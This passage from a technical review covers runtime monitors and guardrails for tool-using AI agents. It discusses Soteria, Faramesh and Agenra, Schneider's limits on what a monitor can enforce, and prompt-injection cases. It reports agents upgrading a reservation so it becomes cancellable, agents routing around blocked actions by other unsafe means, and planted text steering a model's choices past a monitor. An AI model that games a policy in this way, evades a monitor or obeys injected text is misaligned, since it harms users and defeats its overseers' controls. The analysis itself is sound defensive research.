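Soteria had no violations in any row, while each baseline had between 5 and 42. This result is less impressive because the monitor enforces the same formulas that are used to count violations. He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. The result shows that the monitor works, but it doesn't measure compliance with rules that no formula expresses.

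In one run without Soteria, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it without checking whether any of its flights had already been flown. The run received full credit on the benchmark. Soteria would have blocked the cancellation until the agent made the check. But the published cancellation formula accepts any reservation that a lookup shows is in business class, so an agent might still be able to upgrade a reservation in order to cancel it.

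The largest gain, for Opus on the retail tasks, came mainly from completing work that the unguarded agent abandoned. Unguarded Opus made the required change in 57% of the tasks that needed one and transferred 23 tasks to human staff, including one where it had already looked up everything it needed for an exchange. Soteria's plan named the change to make. The banking machine in the earlier experiment had the opposite effect, perhaps because it used the same phases for every request and hid tools, whereas Soteria makes a plan for each request and leaves all tools available.

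On Toolathlon, Soteria's advantage comes largely from how He and colleagues define success. Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks without a guardrail and 8 with Soteria, while Haiku completed 7 without it and 4 with it. Soteria still scores higher because the unguarded agents broke a formula in most of the tasks they completed. One formula requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A user who cares mainly about the finished file might prefer the unguarded agent.

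He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. The table shows success in percent.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44 | 32 |
| with verification | 46 | 32 |
| with sub-plans | 50 | 38 |
| with SpecMonitor | 60 | 62 |

Each of the 50 tasks is worth two percentage points, so the proof added one success for GPT-5.4-mini and none for Gemini. The monitor added five successes for GPT-5.4-mini and 12 for Gemini. Nobody ran the monitor without a plan, a test that would show how much the planning contributes.

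Most of these results come from single runs. In five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%. That difference could easily be due to chance, but AgentSpec also averaged 4.4 violations per run.

Soteria cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as the unguarded agent on the airline and retail tasks, because it writes a new plan after each customer message. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, Soteria cost less than the unguarded agent in all four cases.

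### What a monitor cannot enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a program can enforce if it only watches another program's steps and stops it before a violation. Such a monitor knows what has happened so far, but not what will happen next. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, those that a run breaks at some definite step. Formally, if a run σ breaks the rule *P*, there must be a step *i* after which no continuation τ can repair it:

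σ ∉ *P* ⇒ ∃*i* ∀τ: σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P*.

"No payment before approval" has this form, but a liveness property such as "every approved refund is eventually paid" does not. Schneider gives the example of a seller whose customer has paid. A monitor can block every action by the seller except delivering the service, but it cannot stop the seller from doing nothing.

A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, it cannot guarantee that nobody waits more than 30 seconds, because it can stop a program but cannot stop time from passing. Similarly, if a payment provider doesn't answer, the refund controller can only react when its timer expires.

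Schneider considered monitors that notify the program of a refused step and let it try another, as Soteria does, and found that they cannot enforce any additional rules. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the result to agents that call tools. In Ray's example, a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A gate that allows the payment can't take the money back if no confirmation follows, while one that blocks it also stops agents that would have confirmed. A monitor that holds the payment until the agent confirms could enforce the rule, but only if the agent can confirm before the payment has gone through.

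Soteria's verifier has more information than a monitor because it examines every path through a plan in advance. It can prove that every path that writes a file later reads it back. But the model may still abandon the plan after writing the file, and the monitor can then only report the missing read. He and colleagues call their 100% conformance a hard guarantee, but for rules that require a later step, it is an experimental result. The proof that a plan cannot get stuck has a similar limit, because the passenger may wait forever if the model keeps requesting the wrong tool.

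A monitor that refuses every call breaks no safety rules, so a low number of violations means little without a success rate. Dantas and colleagues cite an experiment on τ-bench in which 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings because they found other unsafe routes. The result comes from one study and needs replication, but it fits Ray's argument that blocking changes what an agent proposes next, so developers cannot reliably predict a gate's effect from runs recorded without the gate.

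Schneider's result also requires that the monitor observes every relevant step and that the program cannot alter the monitor. A rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one. The same problem arose with database writes in the Replit freeze.

### Refusing, holding and failing closed

A controller also needs a rule for what to do when it cannot decide, for example because the service that stores the policy is down. Fatmi (2026) proposes in *Faramesh* that nothing should run in that case. Faramesh converts each request to a standard form, evaluates it against the policy and the state of the system, and permits, defers or denies it. A permitted action gets a signed record that expires and applies only to that action. The program that runs the tools rejects any call without a valid record, so a crash or a missing policy leads to a refusal, which engineers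 call failing closed.

In Fatmi's tests on a single computer, none of 10,000 direct calls to a tool got past this check, and a million duplicate requests led to no double execution. His coverage figure is harder to reconcile with these results. He defines coverage as one minus the share of attempts that ran without a valid record, and reports 0.9993 in normal operation, which would mean that about seven attempts in 10,000 ran without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test, so he may have counted rejected attempts as executions.

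Denying everything uncertain treats a refund that breaks the policy like one whose order record hasn't loaded yet. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, separate the two in a design for agents that change engineering models. Their controller keeps a set *V* of confirmed violations and a set *U* of required facts that are still unknown. For the refund agent, the decisions would be:

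| What the controller knows | *V* | *U* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| the order is too old for a refund | not empty | empty | reject |
| the order service has not answered | empty | not empty | hold |
| the order is too old, and the customer's identity is unknown | not empty | not empty | reject |
| all required checks succeeded | empty | empty | permit |

For a permit, both sets must be empty and the controller must confirm that it has completed every required check, because the sets are also empty when no check has run. In one of the researchers' prototypes, a component always reported that the parts of a model matched, which could hide a known mismatch. The prototype made no hazardous change in 29 test cases, but Wang, Liu and colleagues point out that this result measures agreement with a fixed set of tests, not the probability of safety.

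Soteria also treats the outcome of a request that times out as unknown. Before resending the request, the controller uses the identifier attached to it to check with the other system whether it went through. A refund stuck in PAYING needs the same check.

*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) requires each hold to have a condition that ends it, a deadline, and an outcome if the deadline passes, such as denial or referral to a person, so that no hold lasts forever. When the missing fact arrives, the controller evaluates all the guards again, so it refuses the action if a manager withdrew the agent's permission during the hold.

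Soteria's monitor does not make this distinction. It blocks a cancellation both when the agent has not yet checked for flown flights and when the check found one. The model has to infer from the message whether retrying makes sense.

### What stays trusted around a proved core

Agenra is a language for stating what an agent may do and how often. A monitor enforces these rules, and its central functions have machine-checked proofs in Lean. In the main example in *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), an agent may send the public part of a confidential report to Alice once. The monitor checks where the text came from, whether the address came from the company directory, and whether the agent has already used its one attempt. It counts the attempt before running the mail tool, so a failed delivery also uses it up.

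Even with these proofs, the guarantee depends on several things that the proofs do not cover:

- **Tool behaviour.** The tool that extracts the public part must really remove the confidential fields, and the directory must return the right address.
- **Declarations.** Developers must correctly state what each tool does, which data it reads and how confidential each source is.
- **Reviewers' judgment.** The monitor checks that an approval exists and that nobody has used it before, but not whether the reviewer was right to give it.
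- **The surrounding software.** Ordinary Python code translates the policy and passes calls to the proved core, and the Lean compiler must work correctly.

The policy must also match its author's intent. In the report example, the policy required the text to come from the extraction tool but did not specify which document the tool had to read. An attacker's document could therefore go through the tool, pass every check and use up the only attempt, so the agent could no longer send the real report. A second rule about the tool's input closed this gap, and all six legitimate ways to deliver the report still worked.

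Changes to permissions can also have unexpected effects. Suppose an agent may delete B once and A once, and the monitor uses the first permission that fits. If a developer extends the first permission to cover either object, deleting A uses it up, and the agent can no longer delete B but can delete A a second time. Shivakumar and colleagues built a check for whether a change preserves all the call sequences that were possible before. They tested it on 51 changes they wrote themselves, and it accepted all 21 harmless ones and none of the other 30. A change that preserves the old sequences can still be unsafe, however. For example, raising the limit on sending the report from one to two passes the check but allows a second email.

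### Text planted by an attacker

Prompt injection cannot add a transition to a fixed table, so the refund controller rejects a planted `approved` in COLLECTING. Shivakumar and colleagues designed Agenra for such attacks, assuming that documents and tool results may contain hostile instructions. It is meant to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately.

In Soteria, planted text could also lead the planning model to change the plan. In strict mode the new plan still has to pass the same formulas, so an attacker can add a transition only where the company's rules permit it. Soteria's evaluation used ordinary tasks, not attacks, so it is unknown how often this would happen.

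An attacker can do more by influencing which permitted transition the model chooses and which arguments it supplies. In the full version of the airline plan, an insured passenger may cancel after 24 hours if the reason is health or weather. The planning model gets the reason from the conversation. If planted text causes the model to write "weather", the guard is true and the controller cancels the reservation through valid transitions. The monitor would not detect this because the published formula checks only that the passenger has insurance.

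Newer defences against prompt injection have a similar limit. According to *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), they compare each action with the user's task, separate the agent's instructions from the data it reads, or track where each value came from. One of the tracking systems, Fides, stops an agent from copying a secret into a message. According to its developers' analysis, a secret can still affect which action the agent takes, and an observer may learn something from that choice. Planted text can affect choices in the same way without appearing in any action's arguments. A monitor that looks at one run cannot detect this reliably, because that requires comparing the run with what the agent would have done without the text. Schneider had already shown that information-flow rules are not properties of single runs, so a monitor can enforce them only by also forbidding some harmless behaviour.

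Designers can still reduce what the attacker can influence by taking arguments from trusted records. Agenra takes Alice's address from the directory, and one Soteria formula requires a refund amount to come from a reservation lookup. But Soteria's proof identifies the source only by the tool's name, so if the agent looks up two reservations, the proof does not show whether the amount came from the right one.

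Guards that compare numbers are also harder to manipulate than guards that depend on a model's judgment. A limit on the total amount paid to one recipient holds regardless of the text's content. A rule against emailing personal data needs a model to recognise personal data, and Ray warns that an error rate measured on ordinary messages does not apply to messages an attacker has reworded. For actions that cannot be undone, a person can approve the exact call. In Agenra, such an approval covers one text and recipient, so if the agent edits the text afterwards, it has to request approval again.
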